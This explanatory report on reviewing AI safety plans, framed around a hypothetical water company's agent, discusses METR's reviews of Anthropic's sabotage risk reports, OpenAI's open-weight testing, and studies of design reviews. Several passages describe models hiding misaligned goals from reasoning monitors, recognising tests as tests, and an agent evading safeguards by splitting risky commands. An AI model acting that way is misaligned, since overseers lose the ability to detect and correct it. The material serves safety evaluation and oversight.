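Developers rarely publish both a review's findings and their own response. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an exception. The reports covered models that already existed, so METR could use test results and, in 2026, evidence from public use, which a plan's reviewer would not have. Readers can still follow individual objections from a draft to Anthropic's answer.

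In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), METR's staff received the unredacted draft in August and could question Anthropic's staff. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not punished the model for writing down misaligned reasoning.

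This mattered because Anthropic relied partly on reading the model's reasoning to detect bad intentions, and a model can learn to leave those intentions out of its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published.

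METR found the redactions reasonable after considering their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between secrecy and public interest, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. At METR's request, Anthropic added a description of the redacted evidence it had shared on how its models differed. The water company could treat its network map the same way and ask the reviewers to state publicly whether any finding depends on a location they can't reveal.

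An earlier draft of the review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version contained 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the difference between the counts isn't the number fixed. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without reasoning about them in writing. It recommended better records of incidents, tests of Anthropic's monitoring on models known to misbehave, and research into removing discussions of scheming from training data.

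Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the report. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explains that the team had the same information as the report's writers, checked the facts, did its own analysis of many results and wrote a critique. It disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. METR reached the same conclusion, but it had received a draft of the internal review near the start of its work, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent reviews. Anthropic also gave the internal team the redacted passages of its later report on Claude Opus 4.6.

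Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the drafting and the two reviews led them to change their threat models substantially and supported changes to training that should keep models' reasoning easier to monitor. They don't endorse every criticism. The edits to the report after August mainly clarified the existing situation and added no new safeguards. Under the water company's rules, clearer wording would close a finding about wording but not one about a weak safeguard.

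METR published its 2026 reviews in pairs, which makes the changes easier to trace. For the first pair, Anthropic shared a report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February, received METR's draft review two weeks later and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version and lists the issues METR later removed: two significant, six minor, and one already resolved in private correspondence. METR (2026) advises readers to use this review because it covers the report as METR first received it.

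METR raised two significant issues. Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as a source of dangerous goals, and METR replied that other stages of training could produce them too. METR also asked Anthropic to state more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a testable form. METR accepted all five redactions, although it thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of them.

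METR's two main objections still applied after the revision, according to the March edition of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had not examined in depth whether the model recognised its alignment tests as tests, and it had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. Both editions also made the same recommendations, including that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, its programming agent, instead of 10%. Three weeks was enough time to improve the argument, but new experiments and wider monitoring take longer.

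METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It admitted it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In May 2026, METR was harsher about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not cause a catastrophe by automating research. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of outside evidence, such as METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field (METR, 2026).

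Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as any chance below 50%. Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

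The updated edition of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drops that issue and a minor one about the missing word "modest". METR removed them because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, though Anthropic had not yet done so. METR disclosed this and recommended the original edition. At the water company, a finding should stay open until the promised correction is made. Four significant issues, including the survey's coarse answers, remained in the updated edition, and rewording could not fix them.

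Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews, though it let METR say that they were under way. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. A review also depends on someone asking for it. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request one for the company's August 2026 report.

### The review of OpenAI's testing method

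In 2025, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its testing method while it could still change the tests. It was preparing to release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its gpt-oss models, which would let anyone retrain them for harmful purposes. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI retrained a model itself to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Repeating this work would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked the experts to criticise the method and results instead.

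The reviewers saw a draft paper, details of the training data and results from an earlier model, o4-mini. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, reports that OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. Such a limit helps a developer meet a launch date, but it excludes any flaw that takes months to repair. At the water company, it would have excluded F3, because nobody can hire and train four night operators in that time.

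OpenAI reports that it received 22 recommendations from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers called urgent. For example, it added training data about errors in laboratory procedures, created a new test on such errors using unpublished material, and stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

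OpenAI published its reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model attempt every test several times and count its best attempt. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from doing it everywhere. The second was to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, to set its risk threshold. OpenAI said removing the test would leave a major gap. The third was to run a comparison to show how far an open model could help with questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that its closed models had already answered almost all of the harmless substitute questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

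OpenAI's reason for keeping ProtocolQA is the strongest, because reviewers can compare what each test measures. Its reason for not repeating the attempts is weaker, because it relies on a prediction of what repeating them would show. Both reasons are still more useful than an unexplained refusal, because a later reviewer can challenge them.

OpenAI and METR disagreed about which recommendations had been implemented. METR, which made 17 of them, notes that OpenAI counted 9 of those as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and one only partly addressed. In that one, METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model's abilities "High". OpenAI says it clarified its criteria, but METR found no clear criteria in the published paper. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for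 biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. The thresholds may well be good, but METR couldn't check them. This is why someone other than the person who made a change should close the finding.

### How follow-through fails

Engineers often fix the example in a finding but leave the general flaw. Suppose a tester shows that the command filter blocks "close valve" but allows "set valve opening to 0%". An engineer adds the second command to the forbidden list, and the tester then sets the opening to 1%. The filter should block commands based on their effect on the water supply, not their wording. The first fix for Log4Shell, in December 2021, was also incomplete. It left some configurations open to attack, and within days the Apache Software Foundation issued another version that removed the feature behind the flaw. The test that closes a finding should therefore include variations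 the engineer has not seen.

A finding can also be marked closed before the problem is fixed. The head of operations might close F3 once the rota names someone for every hour of the night. A drill might then reveal that the person on duty has no password for the stop switch, or spends half the shift driving between pumping stations. Even a safeguard that passes its drill may stop working later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a commentary on the company's report, mentions that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The water company should repeat its closing tests on a schedule, for example by planting a dangerous request every month.

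As the launch date approaches, changing a rating may be easier than changing the design. F1 is rated High partly because the reviewers guessed that one unread request in 100,000 is dangerous. If the project lead changes that guess to one in 10 million, the expected accidents over ten years fall from 33 to 0.33 and the rating drops to Serious, although the operators still can't read the requests.

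A reviewer should be able to lower a rating when there is new evidence. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR reduced one issue from significant to minor after Anthropic sent more results from a scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power. The scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and Anthropic's staff had checked those by hand. METR made the change itself and published the original rating with the reason. If the water company's lead has no such evidence and still wants to launch on time, they can ask the board and the hospital to accept F1 as a High risk.

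## What studies show about how many flaws design reviews find

Even if the water company resolves every finding, the hospital is still exposed to the flaws that the reviewers missed. Nobody can tell the board how many of these an AI agent might have, but researchers have measured how well people find flaws in ordinary software designs, and the results should make the board cautious.

### What a good study would measure

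Suppose researchers gave the company's first plan to twenty teams and told half of them to use STRIDE. To score each team's report, they would need a list of the plan's real flaws. They could then count the real flaws the team found, the ones it missed, and its false alarms (reported flaws that don't exist). Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the team reported. A team that reports only F1 has perfect precision but poor recall. Objecting to every line of the plan would give a team good recall but low precision, and the engineers would waste weeks on its false alarms.

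The researchers would also record each team's hours. They would want to know how much harm each review prevented, but that is nearly impossible to measure, because someone would have to build the agent from all twenty revised plans, run each version for years and count the hospitals that lost their water. Most studies count flaws instead, which can mislead because a team that finds ten trivial flaws scores better than one that finds only F3.

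A list of the real flaws is also hard to get. Researchers who plant flaws know how many there are, but planted flaws may be easier to notice than natural ones. Experts can list the design's flaws, but their list will omit any they overlook.

### Experiments on reading requirements

Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992) planted 99 faults in a requirements document and gave it to nine inspection teams that worked separately. An average team found roughly a third of the faults. The nine teams' combined findings covered more than three quarters, because the teams missed different faults.

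Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared ways of reviewing software requirements documents in an experiment with 48 graduate students in teams of three. Some students read as they liked, some used a general checklist, and others each followed a procedure for finding one kind of fault. The students with specialised procedures found roughly a third more faults than the rest, and the checklist users did no better than the students without instructions. A repeat with professional developers gave similar results, but some other repeats found no advantage for the specialised procedures.

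The teams also met to combine their lists, and lost about as many faults in these meetings as they gained, perhaps because a reviewer drops a real fault when a colleague doubts it. This supports Barrett and colleagues' advice that reviewers write down their doubts before they talk to each other. It is also a reason for the water company to keep each reviewer's list after the team has agreed on a joint one.

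### STRIDE on a newspaper's publishing system

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, is the closest match to a review of a plan. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science used Microsoft's technique, STRIDE, to analyse a system that would let a newspaper publish online, working from about 50 pages of design documents. In the first two years, the design had no security controls yet.

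The students had three lectures on the subject and a four-hour supervised session, then about ten days to finish the work at home. They also had a catalogue of known threats. Two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and marked the reports independently. They disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they examined.

In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. An average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 81% and recall was 36%. Finding one correct threat took 33 minutes of a student's time, or about twice that including the write-up. Teams that worked longer did not find more threats.

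Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52, although both used the same method and had the same training. The first team had chosen to analyse a small part of the system, with only seven elements in its diagram. It also raised the most false alarms, 15. A company that hires one team therefore can't assume it will get an average result.

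Students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students did not realise how many threats they were missing. The students did worst on denial of service, where they missed almost three threats for every one they identified correctly.

In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with controls on who could sign in and what users could do. Precision was 76% and recall 31%, close to the earlier figures, although the teams spent almost three times as long on the work.

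The low recall is a measure of how thoroughly students worked through a catalogue of threats they had in front of them. The experts counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system and did not appear in the report, and they counted a reported threat as correct only if it matched a catalogue entry. A student who pointed out that nobody could stop the system at night might have been marked as raising a false alarm. The scoring also gave a serious threat no more weight than a trivial one. The study had no group using another method, so it can't show whether STRIDE helped.

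The third-year teams' requirements hint that STRIDE helped. Before using it, the teams wrote requirements for checking users' identities that simply assumed some check existed. Afterwards, they asked for strong passwords, sessions that expired and monitoring for suspicious sign-in attempts. But there were only four teams, and by then they had also spent many more hours on the system.

Direct comparisons have not clearly shown which review technique is better. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated an experiment that compared reviewing a diagram element by element with reviewing it interaction by interaction, because earlier results were inconclusive on some measures and gave practitioners little evidence for choosing a technique.

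A simple count of threats is not enough to judge a review. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared people in industry who considered risk from the start with those who left it until the end. Those who started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and described the attacks in more detail. Those who left risk until the end found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. The study found no difference in the rate at which the two groups discovered high-priority threats. For the water company, the extra hours would be worthwhile, because finding one more flaw like F3 matters more than finding many minor ones.

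### Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to people who, unlike students in a course, had a system to protect. In 2017, they gave a one-hour class to 25 employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The employees then spent up to an hour applying what they had learned to their own work. They had almost 15 years of experience on average, but none had used a threat-modelling method on the job.

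The participants used a method from military planning called Center of Gravity, not STRIDE. Each person names the one asset their work most depends on, asks what it needs to function, and looks for ways somebody or something could take that away. The answers depended on the person's job. Of 18 technicians, 16 named a piece of technology such as a firewall, while four of six people in supporting roles named something like funding, policies or working relationships. A review team made up only of programmers could easily overlook a staffing problem such as F3.

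Participants took an average of 37 minutes each to produce a plan, and together the plans contained 147 protective measures. The participants judged that 33% of these were new, 31% would improve existing defences and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders thought that 24 of the 25 plans would deal with the threats they described, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out. The researchers had included an invented plan to check that the leaders were paying attention, and the leaders rejected it.

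Stevens and colleagues checked the results after 120 days. The city had added an extra sign-in step to 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five of them. It had put sensors on 1,331 machines that nobody had been monitoring, and staff had used them to identify and respond to 541 attempted intrusions, 59 rated critical. It had also paid outside researchers to look for flaws in a public web service for 24 hours, and they found three.

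These results come closer to measuring harm avoided than anything in the student experiments, but nobody knows how many of the 541 attempts would have done damage. The study also had no comparison group. An extra sign-in step is standard advice, so a consultant with a standard checklist might have achieved as much. Stevens and colleagues reply that the city already followed the official standards and had still not taken these steps.

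The researchers also could not count the threats the employees missed, which is what a board most needs to know about a review. And the employees were examining systems they used every day, whereas the water company's reviewers have only documents.

### STPA against older hazard analyses

Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that STPA finds everything that older methods find and many more scenarios, often at lower cost. They helped develop the method, and most of the comparisons come from people who favour it. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) argued that ARP 4761, an established process for assessing aircraft, has limited effectiveness for modern, complex aircraft because designers can no longer easily recognise harmful interactions or flawed requirements.

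Sulaman and colleagues (2019), who are less committed to STPA than Leveson and Thomas, applied failure mode and effects analysis to a system that helps cars avoid collisions. Their results were similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. The comparison covered only one system and was largely qualitative, so it doesn't refute Leveson and Thomas, but it is a reason not to accept their "many more scenarios" as a general rule.

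Experts from the FAA (the US aviation regulator), NASA, and European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies also tried STPA together on real systems. They discussed how it compared with current approaches and recommended how authorities and industry should use it. Their opinion is useful because they know what a safety assessment needs to contain, but it doesn't measure how many hazards STPA finds.

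A longer list of scenarios can also contain more false alarms or repeat the same problem in different words. To distinguish these from real flaws, the researchers would have to give both teams the same hours and ask engineers to judge the combined list without knowing who wrote each entry.

### Google's pilot and the problem of hindsight

Advocates of STPA most readily cite a pilot study at Google on the reliability of its services. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and identified defects whose discovery at the design stage "would likely have prevented" at least four major incidents.

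The claim is a judgement in hindsight. Someone who already knows about an outage can pick out the scenario that matches it, but an engineer reading the list beforehand would have had to choose that scenario from many others and persuade a manager to pay for the repair, which would also have had to work. *The demon of the gaps*, a Surfing Complexity blog post on reliability, questions estimating a technique's benefit by counting the past incidents it would have prevented. It suggests treating reliability work as a way to improve the odds of avoiding incidents.

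Google's engineers described an outage of this kind for USENIX, a computing association, in December 2024. An automatic program at Google reduces the computing resources reserved for a service when the service isn't using them. In 2021, the program received a false report that a critical service was using very little, and calculated a reduction that would leave the service short. The program waited several weeks before applying the reduction so that somebody could object. But it sent no notice of the reduction, so nobody objected and the outage followed.

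STPA would lead an analyst to this weakness because it requires the analyst to ask what information each controller receives. A reviewer who had never heard of STPA might also have noticed it, just as anyone can notice that nobody reads the water company's log. The engineers say they have since found hundreds of scenarios in other systems before they caused an outage, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. They don't report how many scenarios were unimportant, or what another method would have found in the same time.

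In MIT PSAS's *STPA for Program Management* (2025), two facilitators and the head of a training programme describe a small analysis that took about an hour a week for four months, and 50 hours of work in total. They call the result accurate but not exhaustive.

Skilled people can also spend years on STPA and get little from it. MIT PSAS's *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project whose experienced, talented team was not producing the expected results. The audit happened through luck and because an influential insider understood the method. Failing projects without such a person are probably not audited or presented at conferences, so published accounts are likely to overstate the method's reliability.

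### Whether premortems find real flaws

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events and found that they gave more reasons when they believed the event was certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. Based on these experiments, advocates of the premortem often say that imagining a failure as already certain helps people identify 30% more of the correct reasons for it. "30% more reasons" would be a fairer summary, because the researchers counted reasons and had no way to check whether they were correct.

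Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, and others used more familiar methods, such as listing the plan's pros and cons. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence helps if a team is overconfident, but it would do harm if the plan were sound. The experiment didn't measure how many real flaws each group found, and Klein had invented the premortem.

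A premortem would take the water company an hour and might lead someone to mention the key in the distant van. That is enough reason to hold one, but the company shouldn't drop another part of the review for it.

### Language models as reviewers

Developers are beginning to use language models for parts of a review. In *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, Okamura, Lavesson and Gorschek propose a series of AI steps to support STPA, including its early work on losses and hazards. Mylius thinks models that reason at length before answering may soon become much more reliable at this kind of task.

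False alarms matter more when a model searches for the flaws. A model can write 100 plausible scenarios in a few minutes. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each one, the whole list will take almost 17 hours, and a tired engineer may dismiss a real flaw. A useful trial would therefore compare teams with and without a model over the same total hours, including time spent checking.

A model may also miss the same flaws each time it reads a plan. If the water company had one model review the plan twice and the two lists of flaws agreed almost perfectly, that would be weak evidence that the lists were complete.

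### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The overlap between the flaws that two separate reviewers find can help estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, return them to the lake and check how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws in the company's plan, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10 flaws, or 60%. If A finds 60% of all flaws, then A's 12 flaws are 60% of the total, and the total is 20. In general,

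total = (A × B) / shared = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

The two reviewers know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so the estimate is that four remain.

This works only if the flaws B finds are a fair sample of all the flaws. They usually aren't, because some flaws are obvious and both reviewers find them. Suppose the plan has 40 flaws, 5 easy to find and 35 hard.

| | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
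|---|---|---|---|
| 5 easy flaws | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 35 hard flaws | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| All 40 flaws | 12 | 10 | 6 |

Reviewer A finds one in five of the hard flaws and reviewer B finds five of them, so by chance they would have about one in common, and they do. The easy flaws raise the overlap to six, and the formula again gives a total of 20. The company would expect to find four more flaws when 24 remain, all of them hard to find. Finding F1 takes only simple arithmetic, so it would probably be on both lists. The shared configuration service behind F2 is more likely to be on one list or neither.

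Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000) compared several versions of this method with data from real software inspections. With few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and some estimates were much too low. They recommended a version that accounts for some faults being harder to find than others.

The estimate can also be too high. If a pump engineer and a security specialist look for different things, they might share only two flaws, and the formula would give 60. False alarms also raise the estimate. If two of A's findings and two of B's are mistakes that the other reviewer didn't make, the estimate should be (10 × 8) / 6, or about 13, instead of 20. The shared count also depends on judgement, because two reviewers rarely describe a flaw in the same words. If the company decides that one of the six matches is really two different flaws, the estimate rises to 24.

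The water company should therefore use the calculation only as a warning. If two reviewers with similar skills share few genuine findings, many more flaws probably remain, and the company should pay for another review. But the company can't conclude that the plan is nearly free of flaws just because the reviewers share most of their findings.

### The dispute over late fixes

A review that misses most flaws might still pay for itself if early repairs were far cheaper than late ones, and engineers often say they are. Boehm and Basili wrote in 2001 that fixing a software problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, though they put the figure nearer to five for small, non-critical systems. The claim is still common. Mylius cites "a considerable body of evidence" that the cost rises exponentially, and an engineer writing for Google remembers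 the same pattern from testing computer chips. In a conference talk about STPA at Google, Klein (2025; not the psychologist) showed a chart of the rising cost of defects. He labelled it a coarse characterisation and took its data from a 2018 analysis by the Software Engineering Institute.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017) tested the claim that problems take more effort to resolve in later phases, using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Problems resolved late were not consistently or substantially harder to fix than those resolved soon after they arose. Two of the four researchers worked at the Software Engineering Institute, which produced the data for the Google chart.

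The study doesn't prove that delay is harmless, because its projects used a disciplined process with frequent reviews and careful records, which may have kept late repairs easy. Changing a chip after manufacture also differs from editing a program. But the study is good evidence against applying one multiplier to every project, and a company shouldn't justify a review by assuming that each flaw it finds would be 100 times harder to fix later.

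Delaying a repair can make it much harder or make little difference, as two of the water company's findings show. Night staff for F3 would cost about the same whether the company hired them before or after launch. Giving the safeguards separate configuration services is easy while the system is still a diagram, but might take months once other programs depend on the shared service. With both flaws, the greater risk of waiting is that the hospital could lose its water in the meantime, and that is true even if the repair never becomes more expensive.

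### How far the results apply to AI safeguards

Much of the agent's safety architecture is ordinary software. The permission service, the log and the configuration service resemble parts of the newspaper's publishing system. It is reasonable to expect that most threats reported for these parts will be real and that a single team may miss many others, as Scandariato and colleagues found. Professionals might do better than students, since in the review of DeepMind's safety case, the members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems on a first reading. But the water company's reviewers won't have a complete catalogue of threats to an AI agent, so part of their task is harder.

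The results are much less informative about the model itself. An expert can tell from a design whether a data store lacks encryption, but not whether the agent will split a risky job into small commands. Researchers could not mark a finding about the agent's behavior as correct or incorrect, so they could not calculate recall for such findings.

A missed flaw may be more dangerous in an AI agent's safeguards than in ordinary software, because the agent itself may keep looking for gaps. A review of the safeguards could therefore leave more risk behind than a software review that misses the same number of flaws.

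Results about the reviewers themselves probably transfer better, because people are the same whatever they are reading. Separate teams notice different faults, good findings can get lost in meetings, and people are poor judges of what they have missed. The water company can act on all of this by paying for two separate reviews of moderate length rather than one long one.

The water company could also help fill the gap in the evidence at little cost. Before construction starts, each of the two teams would date and seal a list of its findings, with the hours it had spent. A year after launch, someone outside both teams would compare the lists with the incidents, the near misses and the results of the closing tests, allowing for flaws the company had repaired, since those would cause no incidents. Records from one water company would prove little, but records from twenty could show which kinds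 of flaw reviewers of AI plans usually miss.

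## Cases in which a review found a serious gap, and cases in which it did not

Experiments show how many known flaws people miss, but not whether a company would have repaired a serious one in time. Records of real reviews give some idea of that. For each review, the water company's board should ask how far the design had got, who examined it, what the owner changed, and whether someone would have found the flaw anyway. The last answer is always partly a guess, because nobody can rerun the project without the review.

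### TLS 1.3: a flaw in a draft standard

The TLS protocol encrypts most traffic between browsers and websites and lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, used to fix TLS flaws mostly after somebody published an attack. When its working group began drafting version 1.3 in 2014, it invited researchers to attack the drafts before release.

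In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2016), Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modeled the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 in Tamarin, a program that helps researchers prove that a protocol has a stated security property or find a sequence of messages that breaks it. The draft passed, so they added a feature that the working group planned to include next, which let a server ask a user for proof of identity after the connection had begun. They found that an attacker could then impersonate the user.

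Suppose Alice connects to a dishonest server run by Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob's server. When both connections resume after a break, Charlie copies the random numbers from one to the other so the opening messages match. Bob's server then asks Charlie to prove who he is. Charlie passes the request to Alice, who signs a summary of the messages on her own connection, and he sends her signature to Bob's server, which accepts him as Alice. The attack works even though every program follows the specification, because Alice's signature covers nothing that differs between the two connections.

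Cremers and colleagues posted the attack to the working group's mailing list at the end of October 2015. In draft 11, the signature also covers a message that depends on each connection's secret, so Bob would reject Alice's signature. The water company could make a similar mistake if an operator's approval specified a valve but not the job or the time. The agent could then take an approval given on a quiet afternoon and reuse it on a night when the hospital's other supply route was shut.

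The working group might have closed the gap by luck, because somebody had already suggested the necessary change. But the group didn't know that security depended on it, and could have left it out to keep the protocol simple. Two other teams analysed drafts 11 and 18 with a similar tool, but neither modelled this late proof of identity, so they couldn't have found the flaw.

TLS 1.3 needed more than one analysis because its drafts kept changing. In *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2017), Cremers, Horvat and colleagues wrote that large changes had often made earlier work outdated within months. They built a new model for draft 21 and proved most of the security requirements, but left out two of the eight that the specification lists. They also found that a server may silently reject a user's proof of identity, so the user's program can't determine whether the server has accepted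 it. The earlier analysis of draft 18 had missed this problem.

The researchers who modelled the specification published a copy annotated to show which parts they had modelled and which they had simplified. The water company's reviewers could mark up the plan in the same way to show the board which pages nobody examined.

The IETF published the final TLS 1.3 standard in August 2018. The following year, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack called Selfie, in which an attacker tricks a device into connecting to itself. Earlier security proofs had not covered a device that acts as both client and server with the same secret key. A proof rules out attacks only under its assumptions, so someone still has to review the assumptions.

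### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. This makes it hard to offer AI summaries of long conversations, because these normally require readable text on a company's servers. Meta's answer is Private Processing, in which the phone sends the messages to a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The phone first checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the software inside.

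According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), work on Private Processing began with a threat model, and outsiders audited both the architecture and the implementation. The security firm Trail of Bits did one of these audits in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants spent two engineer-weeks on the design documents and ten on existing infrastructure and code. The firm then checked Meta's fixes in April and May.

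| Severity | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

In one of the high-severity findings, the sealed environment loaded some of its settings after the system had taken the fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to run hostile code, and phones would still have received the correct fingerprint. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings and checks their contents. In another high-severity finding, the phone accepted whatever version of the processor's built-in software the server reported, so a server running an old, vulnerable version could falsely report a newer one. The phone now checks the version against a certificate from the processor's manufacturer.

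Meta only partly resolved two high-severity findings. It cannot yet give full assurance that nobody tampered with a processor before installation, and outsiders cannot rebuild the software from its source to confirm what it does. Meta gave written reasons for leaving each of the eight unresolved findings open. (Hess and colleagues' own summary describes one of those eight as resolved, so readers should rely on the detailed tables.)

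Some of these gaps would probably have been found without the review. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the problems as mistakes in implementation and deployment, and says Meta could have caught many of them by testing what happens when a component misbehaves. Whether Meta would have run those tests before launch is unknown.

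### Two audits of one system

A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the same system in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, 3 rated medium, 14 low and 4 informational. By the end, Meta had fixed 16, accepted the risk of 4 and left one open because of planned work. NCC Group rated no findings high, while Trail of Bits rated eight high. At least four flaws seem to appear in both reports.

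| Flaw | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| The environment loads settings that the fingerprint doesn't cover | High | Low |
| The phone doesn't verify the version of the processor's software | High | Low |
| Approvals of old software never expire | Informational | Medium |
| Meta supplies encryption keys that could identify a user | Medium | Medium |

For the flaw in the settings, both firms describe the same repair, down to a limit of 50 characters. They disagreed about the harm. NCC Group's consultants worried that someone could change network addresses without detection, while those from Trail of Bits saw a way to run hostile code. The severity depended on which route to harm the reviewers had thought of. (The firms also define their ratings differently, and NCC Group's include how hard a flaw is to exploit.)

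According to NCC Group's report, Meta was already arranging for an outside company, Fastly, to supply the encryption keys. Meta's architecture document also already required phones to reject old approvals, but nobody had written the code. A reviewer who read only the plan would have approved that part, which is why a written requirement needs a test that must pass before the requirement is marked complete.

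The scope of a review also affected what it found. Trail of Bits excluded attacks in which a WhatsApp user manipulates the AI model through the text of a message. NCC Group included them and found that a participant might be able to extract parts of a conversation through the summary. NCC Group rated the risk low, and Meta fixed the flaw.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both firms missed. If the firms shared four findings, the formula for two reviewers gives 28 × 21 / 4 = 147 flaws in total, and they had found 45. If they shared eight, it gives about 74, and they had found 41. Both estimates are probably too high, because the firms examined partly different things, and many of the flaws would be trivial. But a board that had paid for only one of these audits should not have assumed that the audit was nearly complete.

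### A disputed repair

One of the repairs is in dispute. Trail of Bits found that an attacker who broke into a sealed environment once could keep the environment's proof of identity and present it to phones indefinitely. Meta then added a random number from the phone to each proof so that an old proof no longer matches, and Trail of Bits marked the finding resolved.

Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* that this is not enough. They modelled several such schemes with ProVerif, a tool similar to Tamarin, and concluded that an attacker could make a phone accept a different machine's genuine proof. The random number shows that the proof is new, but it doesn't tie the proof to the secret that protects the connection. Alice's signature in the draft of TLS 1.3 had much the same weakness.

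Neither audit lists this flaw. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) points out that Trail of Bits did not use formal methods, meaning mathematical models of the kind used on TLS. Trail of Bits now recommends tying the proof to a value derived from the messages that open the connection.

Sardar and colleagues' document is a working draft that the IETF has not endorsed, though a conference has accepted the research behind it. Several other suppliers have acknowledged the problem in their own products, but the draft's timeline lists no acknowledgement by Meta, so it is too early to treat the attack on WhatsApp as confirmed. If the attack works, the repair needed its own review, as the water company's grading rule did.

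### Debate and obfuscated arguments

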